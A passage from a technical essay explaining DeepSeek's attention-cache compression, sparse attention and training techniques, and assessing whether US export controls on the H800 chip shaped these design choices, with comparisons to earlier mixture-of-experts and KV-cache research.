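Absorption increases the arithmetic but greatly reduces the amount of data the chip reads from the cache. Each head compares 512 numbers per earlier token instead of 128, while the chip reads one latent vector for all 128 heads. Each byte read therefore supports about 240 operations, close to the H100's balance point of 295 operations per byte.

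Whether to merge the matrices in advance depends on the chip. V3 also compresses its queries, to 1,536 numbers, which saves memory during training but does not affect the cache. For each head, the merged matrix therefore has 1,536 × 512 = 786,432 numbers, three times as many as the two matrices it replaces. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, simulated V3's attention on a range of hypothetical chips. On most of them, recomputing the merged matrix at every step was faster than reading it from memory. Storing it was faster only on chips with little computing power relative to their bandwidth. Ordinary attention slowed down much more than MLA as the text grew. The simulation covered one user at a time, so much of the data read from memory was the attention parameters, which many users would share.

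### Keeping track of position

Comparing queries with keys does not by itself account for the order of the tokens. Many models add this information with rotary position embedding, which treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a rotated query with a rotated key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

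Rotation gets in the way of absorption. If the model rotated the keys it expands from the latent vector, the score would become

q(i,t)·(R(s−t) × A(i) × c(s)),

where R(s−t) is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. R stands between the query and A(i) and is different for every earlier token. The model could no longer multiply the query by one matrix and use the result for the whole text.

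DeepSeek solved this by giving position its own key. The model computes a vector r(s) of 64 numbers directly from h(s), rotates it, and shares it among all heads. Each head also gets a second query p(i,t) of 64 numbers, which the model rotates too. The score is then

[q(i,t)·k(i,s) + p(i,t)·r(s)] / √(128 + 64).

The latent vector appears only in the first term, which contains no rotation, so absorption works there. The model has to store r(s) as well as c(s).

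### What V3 stores for each token

For each token, V3 stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the figures for two dense models that use grouped-query attention, Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

| Model | Layers | Bytes per token in each layer | Bytes per token | Gigabytes for 100,000 tokens |
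|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 1,152 | 70,272 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 4,096 | 327,680 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 4,096 | 516,096 | 51.6 |

At the H100's memory bandwidth, reading the cache for 100,000 tokens once takes about 15 milliseconds for Llama and 2 milliseconds for V3. The caches for a hundred users with 100,000 tokens each would fill the memory of 65 H100s for Llama and nine for V3.

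Llama's cache is about 7.3 times as large as V3's, partly because V3 uses MLA and partly because Llama has about twice as many layers. In each layer, Llama stores 3.6 times as much as V3. Multi-query attention with heads of the same size would need only 512 bytes per layer, less than half of what V3 stores. Whether MLA is the better choice therefore depends on whether it preserves quality better than sharing keys and values across heads does.

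The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says MLA performs comparably to ordinary attention with separate keys and values for every head, and relies on DeepSeek's earlier work on V2 for the evidence. Some loss is possible in principle, because all the information later tokens can use from an earlier one has to fit into 576 numbers per layer. Training adjusts the down-projection to keep what is most useful for prediction. V3's test results show that a model can perform very well under this limit, but not whether V3 would have performed better without it.

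MLA saves memory, which the 2022 chip rules did not restrict. Companies with H800s therefore had the same reason to want a smaller cache as companies with H100s, which was to serve more users on each chip.

### Reading only part of the text

MLA makes each stored vector smaller, but the number of vectors still grows with the length of the text, and the model still compares every new token with all of them. With a million-token text, V3's cache would need 70 gigabytes per user. Attention would need about 17 trillion operations for each new token, compared with about 74 billion for the multiplications by the model's parameters.

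DeepSeek addressed the second problem in V3.2 with sparse attention. A small extra component, which DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer, gives every earlier token a rough score. The main attention then reads only the tokens with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the indexer in the form that V4 inherited. It has several small heads, each with its own query, and one short key for each stored entry. The score of entry s for the new token t is

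I(t,s) = Σ w(t,j) × max(0, x(t,j)·y(s)), where the sum runs over the indexer's heads j.

Here x(t,j) is the query of indexer head j, y(s) is the entry's short key, and w(t,j) is a weight that the model computes from the new token. For example, with two heads weighted 0.6 and 0.4, an entry whose products with the two queries are 2 and −1 scores 1.2, because the negative product counts as zero. An entry with products of 1 and 3 scores 1.8, so the model would choose it first.

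Sparse attention reduces how much the model computes and how much of the cache it reads, but it does not by itself shrink the cache. The model may skip an entry for the current token but use it for a later one, so it has to keep them all. It also has to store the indexer's keys. The indexer still scores the whole text for each new token, but the method saves work overall because this scoring takes far less computation than full attention.

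An indexer with random parameters would choose useless entries, so DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with ordinary, dense attention for the first trillion tokens. It introduced sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens, first training the indexer alone for a short time and then letting it select what the model reads. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with dense attention for longer.

### Merging neighbouring tokens

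V4 reduces the number of entries by merging neighbouring tokens in two ways. Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry and uses the indexer to choose among the entries. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries without an indexer. Most layers of V4-Pro alternate between the two methods.

In simplified form, the merged entry for a block of tokens is a weighted average,

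C = Σ z(s) × c(s), where the sum runs over the tokens s in the block.

The model computes the weights z(s), which add up to one, from the tokens. It computes separate weights for each of the 512 numbers in the vector, so an entry can take some of its numbers mainly from one token and some mainly from another. If the four tokens have the values 5, 1, 2 and 3 in some position and the weights there are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the merged value is 4.1, of which 3.5 comes from the first token. In compressed sparse attention, each entry also draws on the four tokens before its own block, which makes the boundaries between blocks less abrupt.

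Each entry then serves as both key and value for every head. This is a stricter form of multi-query attention, but with vectors of 512 numbers where Llama's heads use 128. It also resembles MLA after absorption, when all heads compare their queries with the same latent vector. Because the entries carry position information and also act as values, each token's absolute position would end up in the output. V4 removes the absolute position by rotating part of the output back.

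A token can't use information from tokens that come after it, so it can't read the merged entry for its own unfinished block. Recent tokens also tend to matter most for predicting the next one. V4 therefore also stores the latest 128 tokens unmerged, and every layer reads them directly.

For a text of a million tokens, a layer with compressed sparse attention has 250,000 entries, of which V4-Pro reads 1,024, plus the 128 most recent tokens. A layer with heavily compressed attention has about 7,800 entries and reads them all. The sparse layers can find specific details, while the heavily compressed layers provide a coarse view of the whole text and store far fewer entries.

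DeepSeek estimates that with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10 per cent of its cache, although it has more active parameters. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 per cent. The comparison counts operations on numbers with fewer bits as less computation. Part of the memory saving comes from storing most of V4's cache in 8-bit formats, which nearly halves its size compared with 16-bit storage. The settings in *DeepSeek-V4* imply that V4-Pro's cache takes roughly 5,000 bytes per token, or about 5 gigabytes for a million tokens.

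The indexer now accounts for much of the remaining computation. Scoring 250,000 entries takes V4-Pro about 4 billion operations per layer, while attention to the chosen entries and the recent tokens takes about 0.3 billion. The indexer uses 4-bit numbers, so each operation takes less computing power, but the number of operations still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### Sharing one cache among layers

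V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, addresses both the indexer's computation and the remaining memory use. DeepSeek (2026) attributes the changes to the spread of AI agents, which read long inputs such as code and search results and return to the same material many times. DeepSeek's servers keep the caches of earlier requests on disk to avoid processing the same text again, so the size of the cache also determines how much disk space and data transfer the service needs.

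The main change is that layers share entries. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and the first two read only the latest 128 tokens. The next 18 form three groups of six. In each group, the first layer creates one entry for every two tokens, and the other five reuse those entries and the indexer's selection. The last 20 layers share one set of entries, with one entry per token, and every fourth layer makes a new selection. DeepSeek dropped heavily compressed attention.

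The model thus stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token across all its layers. Each entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits each, which take up 288 bytes with their scaling factors, and the indexer's key adds 68 bytes. The total is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash uses and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model used. For a million tokens, the cache is 0.89 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the latest tokens. The cache is smaller even though its entries are more detailed, each covering one or two tokens instead of the four or more covered by an entry in V4.

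Another change reduces the computation needed to process a prompt. The upper 20 layers compute their shared entries from the output of the twentieth layer, so most prompt tokens need to pass through only the lower half of the model. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters per token to process a prompt and 16 billion to generate text.

DeepSeek also limited the indexer's search. The first of the upper 20 layers scores the whole text and marks up to 2,048 blocks of eight positions as candidates. Later selections search only these positions, at most 16,384, and choose 512 of them. According to DeepSeek, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

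The last change is that V4.1-Flash no longer stores the unmerged vectors of recent tokens on disk. These vectors took up nearly half of V4's disk cache because every layer has its own. If they are missing when a user returns, the model reprocesses the last 128 tokens, which gives an approximate result. An exact reconstruction would require reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer involved. Together with the smaller cache entries, this change reduces the disk cache to about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's.

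### Measured effects on quality

The table lists each model's cache size and its base version's score on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding and reasoning over long texts. The cache sizes for the first three models are estimates based on DeepSeek's settings and percentages. The scores come from DeepSeek's own tests.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Cache (bytes per token) | LongBench-V2 |
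|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 671 | 37 | about 50,000 | 40.2 |
| V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | about 3,600 | 44.7 |
| V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | about 5,000 | 51.5 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 | 8 or 16 | 890 | 45.2 |

Both V4 models outscore V3.2 with a cache about a tenth the size or smaller. Compression may still have lowered their scores, because DeepSeek also collected more long documents for V4's training, which could have offset any drop.

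V4.1-Flash scores only half a point higher than V4-Flash on this test, despite having almost twice as many parameters. Its gains elsewhere are often larger, for example from 68.3 to 74.1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 69.5 to 79.4 on the programming test HumanEval. This difference is only weak evidence that stronger compression hurts the handling of long texts, since the model also got worse at a multilingual mathematics test that involves no long texts.

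V4's performance declines most clearly as texts get longer. On MRCR, OpenAI's test of retrieving particular passages from a long conversation, its results are stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9) but ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.3). The order was the same on CorpusQA, a test of answering questions about large collections of documents, where Claude scored 71.7, V4-Pro 62.0 and Gemini 53.8. Compressed attention evidently works well enough for V4-Pro to compete with these models at this length.

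DeepSeek also checked some of the smaller approximations. Rounding the indexer's scores from 32 to 16 bits in V4 doubled the speed of selection, and the indexer still found 99.7 per cent of the entries. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek describes the loss from 4-bit storage as marginal and that from approximate reconstruction as negligible. It kept the vectors of the most recent tokens at 8 bits because they are more sensitive to rounding. DeepSeek found no systematic decline in its internal tests, but it warns that in untested situations the indexer may select the wrong entries or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

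## Which design choices can be traced to the restricted H800 chip?

DeepSeek's engineers connect parts of V3's design to the export controls. Zhao and colleagues write that the H800's NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900 "for regulatory compliance". To work around this limit, they avoided a common way of splitting matrices among chips, scheduled data transfers to run during calculation, and let each token use experts on only a few servers.

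Zhao and colleagues write that policy also limited the number of chips DeepSeek installed. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name the policies, but legal sales of the H800 to China ended in November 2023, a year before DeepSeek released V3. The controls may therefore have affected V3 both by slowing the links inside each server and by limiting the number of chips.

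This account shows what the engineers had in mind, but not what they would have done with unrestricted chips.

### The same model on H100s

The H100 has faster NVLink than the H800 inside a server, but both chips use the same InfiniBand cards between servers. DeepSeek put eight of these cards in each server, one per chip, and each card carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. Nvidia's standard H100 server also has eight, although Zhao and colleagues present DeepSeek's cards as compensation for the H800's slower NVLink. A cluster of H100s would therefore have the same bottleneck between servers.

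*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how Nvidia engineers tuned the training of V3's architecture on 1,024 H100s and on 256 GB200s, a newer chip whose NVLink connects up to 72 chips. This comes close to the experiment needed to isolate the H800's effect. If the engineers also needed a technique on H100s, the H800's slow NVLink can't be the main reason for it. The test works better for training methods than for the model's design, which Nvidia took from DeepSeek.

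### Avoiding tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits a matrix across several chips, which then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer. Engineers usually keep it within a server, where the chips can exchange data over NVLink. This exchange takes more than twice as long on H800s as on H100s, and Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training for this reason.

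Instead of tensor parallelism, DeepSeek used pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips different layers. Each group passes only the tokens' vectors to the next, but some chips are idle at the start and end of each batch. DeepSeek divided V3's layers among 16 groups of chips and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. To fit the model into the chips' memory without tensor parallelism, it recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, including the keys and values that MLA expands from its short vectors. It also kept a running average of the parameters in the servers' main memory rather than on the chips.

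On H100s, Nvidia's engineers used eight pipeline stages and split the attention matrices between two chips, which is called tensor parallelism. The attention parameters were therefore divided 16 ways in both clusters, but the faster NVLink allowed Nvidia to replace half of the pipeline splitting with tensor parallelism. Nvidia did not split the experts this way, because their matrices are already small and splitting them further makes any chip less efficient. On the GB200, which has more memory, Nvidia used no tensor parallelism. It generally advises using as little tensor parallelism as memory allows.

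The H800 therefore probably influenced how DeepSeek divided the attention computation across chips, but this was a modest change to the training set-up and did not affect the finished model. DeepSeek even uses tensor parallelism across four chips for attention when it runs V3 for users on H800s.

### Sending data during calculation

In V3, exchanging tokens between experts on different servers takes about as long as the calculation itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. If the chips exchanged tokens and calculated in turn, they would spend only about half their time calculating.

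DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that keeps the chips calculating for one small batch of text while the vectors of another travel between chips. It pairs a batch going forward through the model to make predictions with one going back to work out corrections. It splits each layer's work into attention, sending tokens out, running the experts and returning the results.

DualPipe also splits the backward pass calculation in two. Earlier layers need the first part before they can continue, but the second only adjusts the layer's own parameters, so the chips can do it when they would otherwise be idle. DualPipe feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the waiting at the start and end but requires two copies of the parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues, a training step took about 20 seconds, including about two seconds of such waiting.

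DeepSeek also assigned 20 of each H800's 132 parallel processors, called streaming multiprocessors, to communication, which leaves 15 per cent fewer for calculation. These processors forward vectors between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy data in and out of memory, and add up the experts' results. DeepSeek programmed them partly with low-level instructions so that they would interfere less with the other processors. It has asked chip makers to build separate hardware for this work.

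H100s need the same measures. Nvidia's engineers found that exchanging tokens between servers would take nearly half of each training step with standard software. DeepSeek's published communication library, DeepEP, reduced this to 30–40 per cent, and a schedule similar to DualPipe reduced the remaining delay to less than 5 per cent. DeepEP used 20 processors per chip on the H100s too, which made matrix multiplication about 20 per cent less efficient. On the GB200s, the 64 chips that shared a layer's experts were all on one NVLink network, so Nvidia did not need to overlap communication with calculation. Both choices therefore result from the slow network between servers, which the H800 and H100 share.

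DeepSeek had also worked with slow networks before the controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's cluster of 10,000 A100s, which dates from 2021. To save money, DeepSeek bought a version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary expansion slots and at first had no NVLink. Eight chips shared one InfiniBand card, so each had about 3 gigabytes per second, a sixteenth of what a chip has in the H800 cluster. The cluster cost about half as much as Nvidia's standard design and delivered about 80 per cent of the performance.

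DeepSeek made up for the slow links with software. During training, the chips in such a cluster have to combine the corrections each has worked out. DeepSeek's software sent these corrections to the servers' ordinary processors, which added them up while the AI chips kept calculating. In one test on an image-recognition model, this halved the training time compared with standard software. An and colleagues give cost as the motive, and no US rule restricted the A100 when DeepSeek planned the cluster.

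The H800's slower NVLink seems to have reduced DeepSeek's speed only slightly. Zhao and colleagues report 385 or 432 trillion operations per second per chip, depending on how they count attention operations. Nvidia reached 368 trillion on its H100s. The two clusters differed in size, software and batch size, so these figures do not show that the H800 is faster for this work, but they are hard to reconcile with a large slowdown from its NVLink.

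### Limiting each token to four servers

Node-limited routing is the only one of these workarounds that changes the model itself. During training, DeepSeek places each layer's 256 routed experts on eight servers, with 32 per server and four per chip. The router chooses eight experts for each token.

If sending one token's vector to another server over InfiniBand takes time t, sending it to eight experts on eight different servers takes 8t. If several experts are on the same server, the chip can send the vector there once, and the receiving chip passes copies to its neighbours over NVLink. The time on InfiniBand then depends only on the number of servers. DeepSeek limits this number to four, so the time is at most 4t.

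To apply the limit, the router adds up the two highest expert scores on each server and keeps the four servers with the largest sums. It then chooses the best eight of the 128 experts on those servers. A server whose two best experts score 0.9 and 0.1 has a sum of 1.0 and ranks below one with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, so a token can miss its highest-scoring expert. Zhao and colleagues say they tested the rule's effect on accuracy but give no figure for it.

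The fall from 8t to 4t is the best case. Eight experts chosen at random would be on about 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so the typical saving is closer to a quarter than a half.

Zhao and colleagues list this rule among their responses to the H800, but their arithmetic doesn't support attributing it to the chip's slower NVLink. The rule saves time because NVLink is faster than InfiniBand. On the H800, NVLink achieves about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, so it can pass on 3.2 copies of a vector in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* concludes that a token could use up to 13 experts on four servers without adding communication time.

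At the same efficiency, an H100's NVLink would reach about 360 gigabytes per second and could pass on about seven copies. Limiting a token's experts to fewer servers would then keep saving time until the limit reached about 1.1 servers. On H800s, the savings would stop at 2.5 servers, because NVLink would become the bottleneck. The restriction thus made node-limited routing less useful than it would have been on the H100, though DeepSeek had good reason to adopt the rule on either chip.

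### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most developers trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's matrix multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. The smaller format also halves the memory needed for many intermediate results and halves the data that chips send when they pass tokens to experts.

An 8-bit number can represent only 256 values, so software multiplies a set of numbers by a common factor before rounding, chosen so that the largest of them just fits into the format. In the format DeepSeek uses, the largest possible value is 448. If the largest number in a table is 100, the factor is 4.48. A value of 0.0002 in the same table then becomes about 0.0009, which the format rounds to zero. If the small number instead belongs to a group whose largest member is 1, the factor is 448 and the computer stores the number as roughly 0.00019, an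 error of about 4 per cent.

DeepSeek gives each run of 128 numbers in a token's vector its own scaling factor, and does the same for each 128 × 128 block of parameters, so an unusually large number ruins precision only within its own group.

DeepSeek found that the H800 also introduces errors when it adds up products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of precision in these sums. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also keeps higher precision for the router, the attention calculation and the master copy of the parameters.

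To test the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens each. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error of models trained with 16-bit numbers, a difference DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between training runs.

The H100 does arithmetic in the same way as the H800, so neither the benefit of 8-bit training nor its imprecise sums are specific to the H800. Nvidia's engineers used 8-bit training on both the H100 and the GB200. On H100s, it also freed the memory they needed to overlap communication with calculation.

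Scarcity may still explain why DeepSeek adopted 8-bit training early. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia's software had supported it for some time, but no open-source large model had used it before V3. With two thousand chips, DeepSeek had more to gain from doubling their speed than a laboratory with plenty of chips, which could avoid the engineering work and the risk of a failed training run. This explanation is inferred from timing, and companies that keep their methods secret may have used 8-bit training earlier.

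DeepSeek also tried a special 8-bit format for the results that experts send back, which V3 sends as 16-bit numbers. The format was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did not adopt it because converting the data would have added 50 to 100 per cent to the communication work.

### The speed limit on generating text

Zhao and colleagues also estimate how fast the network lets V3 generate text. They assume that each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. A token's vector has about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, eight routed and one shared. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. In one layer, a chip therefore transfers

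(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 = 6.05 million bytes,

which takes 121 microseconds at InfiniBand's 50 gigabytes per second. The system alternates between two batches so that one can calculate while the other communicates, and each layer takes two such periods, or 242 microseconds. With 61 layers, a token takes 14.8 milliseconds, so each user receives at most 67 tokens per second.

In a GB200 system with 72 chips on one NVLink network, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the same transfer takes 6.7 microseconds and a token takes 0.82 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both limits are theoretical because they leave out network delays and assume that calculation takes no longer than communication, although attention often does when the text is long.

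An H100 cluster with the same InfiniBand cards would also have a ceiling of 67 tokens per second. The eighteenfold difference comes from connecting 72 chips with fast links, which Nvidia offers only with its newer Blackwell chips. US rules have kept those chips out of China. The controls therefore limit how fast DeepSeek can run a model like V3, but the H800's reduced NVLink speed isn't the cause.

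DeepSeek's partial remedy was multi-token prediction, an idea other researchers had already published. A small extra module predicts one token further ahead than the main model, which then checks the prediction while computing the following token. The main model accepts 80 to 90 per cent of these predictions, so it generates text 1.8 times as fast. The method works on any chip with spare computing power during generation.

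### Slow links make MoE harder

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models need less calculation but more communication between chips, so the design suits a company with too few chips better than one whose only problem is slow links. Nvidia's engineers call MoE training fundamentally communication-bound, because each token needs too little calculation to keep the chips busy during data transfers. Matrix multiplication takes up about 70 per cent of the running time for Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model, but less than 50 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

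Their measurements also show that sending tokens to experts takes longer when the experts are spread over more chips and servers. With Nvidia's fastest software, sending a batch took 0.66 milliseconds when the experts were on eight H100s in one server, and 4.6 milliseconds when they were on 64 H100s in eight servers. On GB200s, the same change increased the time only from 0.39 to 0.68 milliseconds.

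The statement that policy limited DeepSeek's cluster to about two thousand H800s is direct evidence that export controls contributed to its chip shortage, but they may not have been the only cause. That number excludes the 10,000 older A100s, and DeepSeek was already building cheaply in 2021, when it could have bought better equipment. A small company would also have wanted to reduce computation to save money.

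### V4 drops the server limit

DeepSeek dropped node-limited routing in V4. This would be expected if the routing were a workaround for the H800 and the company had moved to other hardware, but *DeepSeek-V4* mentions only a new way of dividing the work among chips, not new hardware.

The limit also matters less in V4, which routes each token to six experts. If those experts were chosen at random, they would be spread across about 4.4 of eight servers on average, barely more than V3's limit of four.

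DeepSeek also improved the overlap. Its new software divides a layer's experts into small groups and starts calculating for one group as soon as its tokens arrive, while the tokens for the next are still on their way. When running finished models, this made the software 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions without the overlap. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro performs 6 × h × d operations and transfers 3 × h bytes, where h is the length of the token's vector and d is the expert's inner width of 3,072. Calculation can hide the transfers completely if the chip performs no more than

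6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations

in the time it takes to transfer one byte.

An H800 running at its peak 8-bit speed of about 1,979 trillion operations per second would need a link of about 320 gigabytes per second to meet this condition. Its NVLink supplies 200 in each direction, while the H100's supplies 450, so by this measure the cut to NVLink matters, but only for traffic inside a server. Traffic between servers goes through InfiniBand cards, which at 50 gigabytes per second fall far short with either chip. Chips run below their peak speed in practice, so the actual requirement is lower, but the method clearly benefits from fast links among all the chips that share the experts.

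DeepSeek tested the new software on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend. Its list of training settings for V4 gives the amount of text, batch sizes and learning rates, but not the type or number of chips. Faster links, better software and the smaller number of experts per token could each explain why DeepSeek no longer needed the limit.

### Sorting the choices

The table gives the explanation that best fits the evidence for each of V3's main design choices. "Any chip" means the choice would also have made sense for a company with enough unrestricted H100s.

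| Choice | Best explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Specific to the H800, in part | On H100s, Nvidia used it for attention but not for experts |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | Any chip | H100 clusters need it too, because InfiniBand is the bottleneck |
| Assigning processors to communication | Any chip | DeepEP uses 20 processors on the H100 as well |
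| Node-limited routing | Any chip | The H100's faster NVLink would make the rule more useful |
| Multi-token prediction | Any chip | It speeds up generation wherever chips have spare computing power |
| Multi-head latent attention | Any chip | It saves memory, and the H800 has as much as the H100 |
| 8-bit training | Scarce compute, probably | It works equally well on the H100, but DeepSeek adopted it early |
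| Fine-grained mixture-of-experts | Scarce compute | It saves calculation but adds traffic, which slow links make harder |

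## Would the same designs have appeared without the controls?

Any laboratory with a limited budget has reason to use designs that save compute, whether or not a government restricts its access to chips. Crediting the export controls with a design therefore requires showing that Chinese laboratories would otherwise have adopted it later or not at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so all the evidence is indirect.

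CSIS quotes Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, as calling China's gains in efficiency "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions" and arguing that the United States "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* (2025) makes a milder claim, that Chinese companies adapted to the controls through new architectures, greater efficiency and open-source collaboration.

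Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, went further in January 2025, writing that all of DeepSeek's decisions in designing V3 "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". His main example is the 20 processors on each chip that DeepSeek set aside for communication. He thinks that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimizations. He also thinks American laboratories had not spent much time on optimization because it was easier to buy better chips from Nvidia.

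Thompson's version is the easiest to test, and the evidence counts against it. Nvidia's engineers set aside 20 processors per chip when they trained V3's architecture on H100s. Thompson also says the H800 lacks memory bandwidth, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 and differs in its network bandwidth. Zhang's claim is harder to refute because it does not depend on any particular chip. It could be true even if all of DeepSeek's techniques also worked well on an H100.

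### Mixture-of-experts before October 2022

The idea of training several experts together with a router dates from 1991. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* surveyed research on sparse versions in September 2022, a month before the first chip rule.

Google did much of the early work on mixture-of-experts models. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues added a layer of experts to a pre-transformer language model and ran only the few that scored highest for each word. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters. In one series of tests, they raised the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping four active at a time and the computation per word constant. Each expert had about a million parameters. The model with 4,096 experts had 24 per cent lower perplexity than ordinary models that used the same computation. It also slightly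 beat the best published result on the same test (34.1 against 34.7) with 6 per cent of the computation.

Shazeer and his co-authors also ran into problems that DeepSeek later worked on. Their router kept choosing the same few experts, so they added penalties for uneven use. They warned that the network between chips could become a bottleneck, and showed that the amount of calculation an expert does per unit of data sent is proportional to its inner width. The same relationship determines how well DeepSeek-V4 can hide its data transfers. Splitting experts into narrower ones therefore makes slow links a bigger problem, which is another reason to doubt that the H800 pushed DeepSeek toward small experts.

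Shazeer and colleagues said they used experts because compute was scarce. The compute needed for training rises roughly with the square of a model's size when the training text grows along with the model, and they wrote that improvements in computing power had not kept up. They worked at Google, which owned some of the largest data centres in the world and could buy any chip it wanted.

Chinese researchers built very large models of this type in 2021. The table lists the main examples and the dates of their papers or announcements.

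| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsely-gated MoE | Google | January 2017 | 137 |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 |
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1,600 |
| M6-100B | Alibaba | March 2021 | 100 |
| M6-T | Alibaba | May 2021 | over 1,000 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Tsinghua University and partners | June 2021 | 1,750 |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | October 2021 | over 10,000 |

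Alibaba's first model in the table ran on 128 A100s. According to *M6* (2021), it reached a prediction error of 2.297, close to the 2.253 of a dense model with 10 billion parameters, in half the training time.

Two months later, *M6-T* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) described a model with more than a trillion parameters trained on 480 V100s, where Google had used 2,048 of its own TPU cores. The paper also tested some of the choices that DeepSeek would face. When each token went to one, two or four experts, with computation held roughly constant, perplexity on a set of image captions fell from 9.72 to 8.84 and then 8.52. Adding the usual penalty for uneven load made the model slightly worse, raising perplexity from 9.72 to 9.97. Alibaba's results thus pointed toward DeepSeek-V3's design three years earlier, since V3 uses more experts per token than these earlier designs and has almost no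 such penalty.

*M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) then described a model with over 10 trillion parameters, trained on 512 V100s in ten days. At first, all the layers shared one set of parameters, which saved memory and reduced traffic between chips. The researchers later gave each layer its own copy and continued training. In a smaller test, the version with shared parameters processed 248 samples per second, and the version without sharing processed 48. Ten days is a short training run for such a large model, so its size is a poor guide to its quality. But the paper shows that Alibaba's researchers were looking for ways to train huge models with "limited resources" a year before the controls.

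Tsinghua University released the 1.75-trillion-parameter version of Wu Dao in June 2021. The university's Knowledge Engineering Group later explained that it had built the model by adding 480 experts to a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters. *FastMoE* (2021) describes the free software that Tsinghua researchers had published in March 2021 for training such models on Nvidia chips.

By 2022, the same group had written that MoE models did not perform as well as dense models of the same scale, and its next large model, GLM-130B, was dense. It again had trouble finding enough chips. The shortage was severe, and it came from a lack of money. Tsinghua KEG says no organization wanted to sponsor a project of that size and give the result away until the start-up Zhipu AI provided 96 servers with A100s in April 2022.

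Interest in MoE was returning in countries that the controls did not affect, although the controls could in principle have brought back some Chinese researchers who had turned away from it before October 2022. Thompson himself describes OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, as an MoE model believed to have 16 experts. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and sends each token to two of eight experts. Mistral was small and had far less money than its American rivals, but it could legally buy any Nvidia chip. DeepSeek published its fine-grained design a month after Mixtral's release.

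The two features that distinguish DeepSeek's version, small experts and shared experts, also have precedents. The 4,096 experts in Google's 2017 model were small even by the standards of the time. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) describes something close to a shared expert, a layer that sends every token through one fixed network as well as a chosen expert. DeepSeek's contribution was to combine the two features, test the combination carefully and make it work in a very large model.

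### Smaller caches and sparse attention before DeepSeek

Google's researchers had also been working on the KV cache for years. Noam Shazeer presented multi-query attention in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) as a way to generate text with much less memory bandwidth. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention and described loading parameters, keys and values as a severe bottleneck in text generation. It also showed how to convert an existing model to multi-query attention with 5 per cent of its original training compute. These researchers were responding to the gap between computing speed and memory speed, which affects every modern AI chip.

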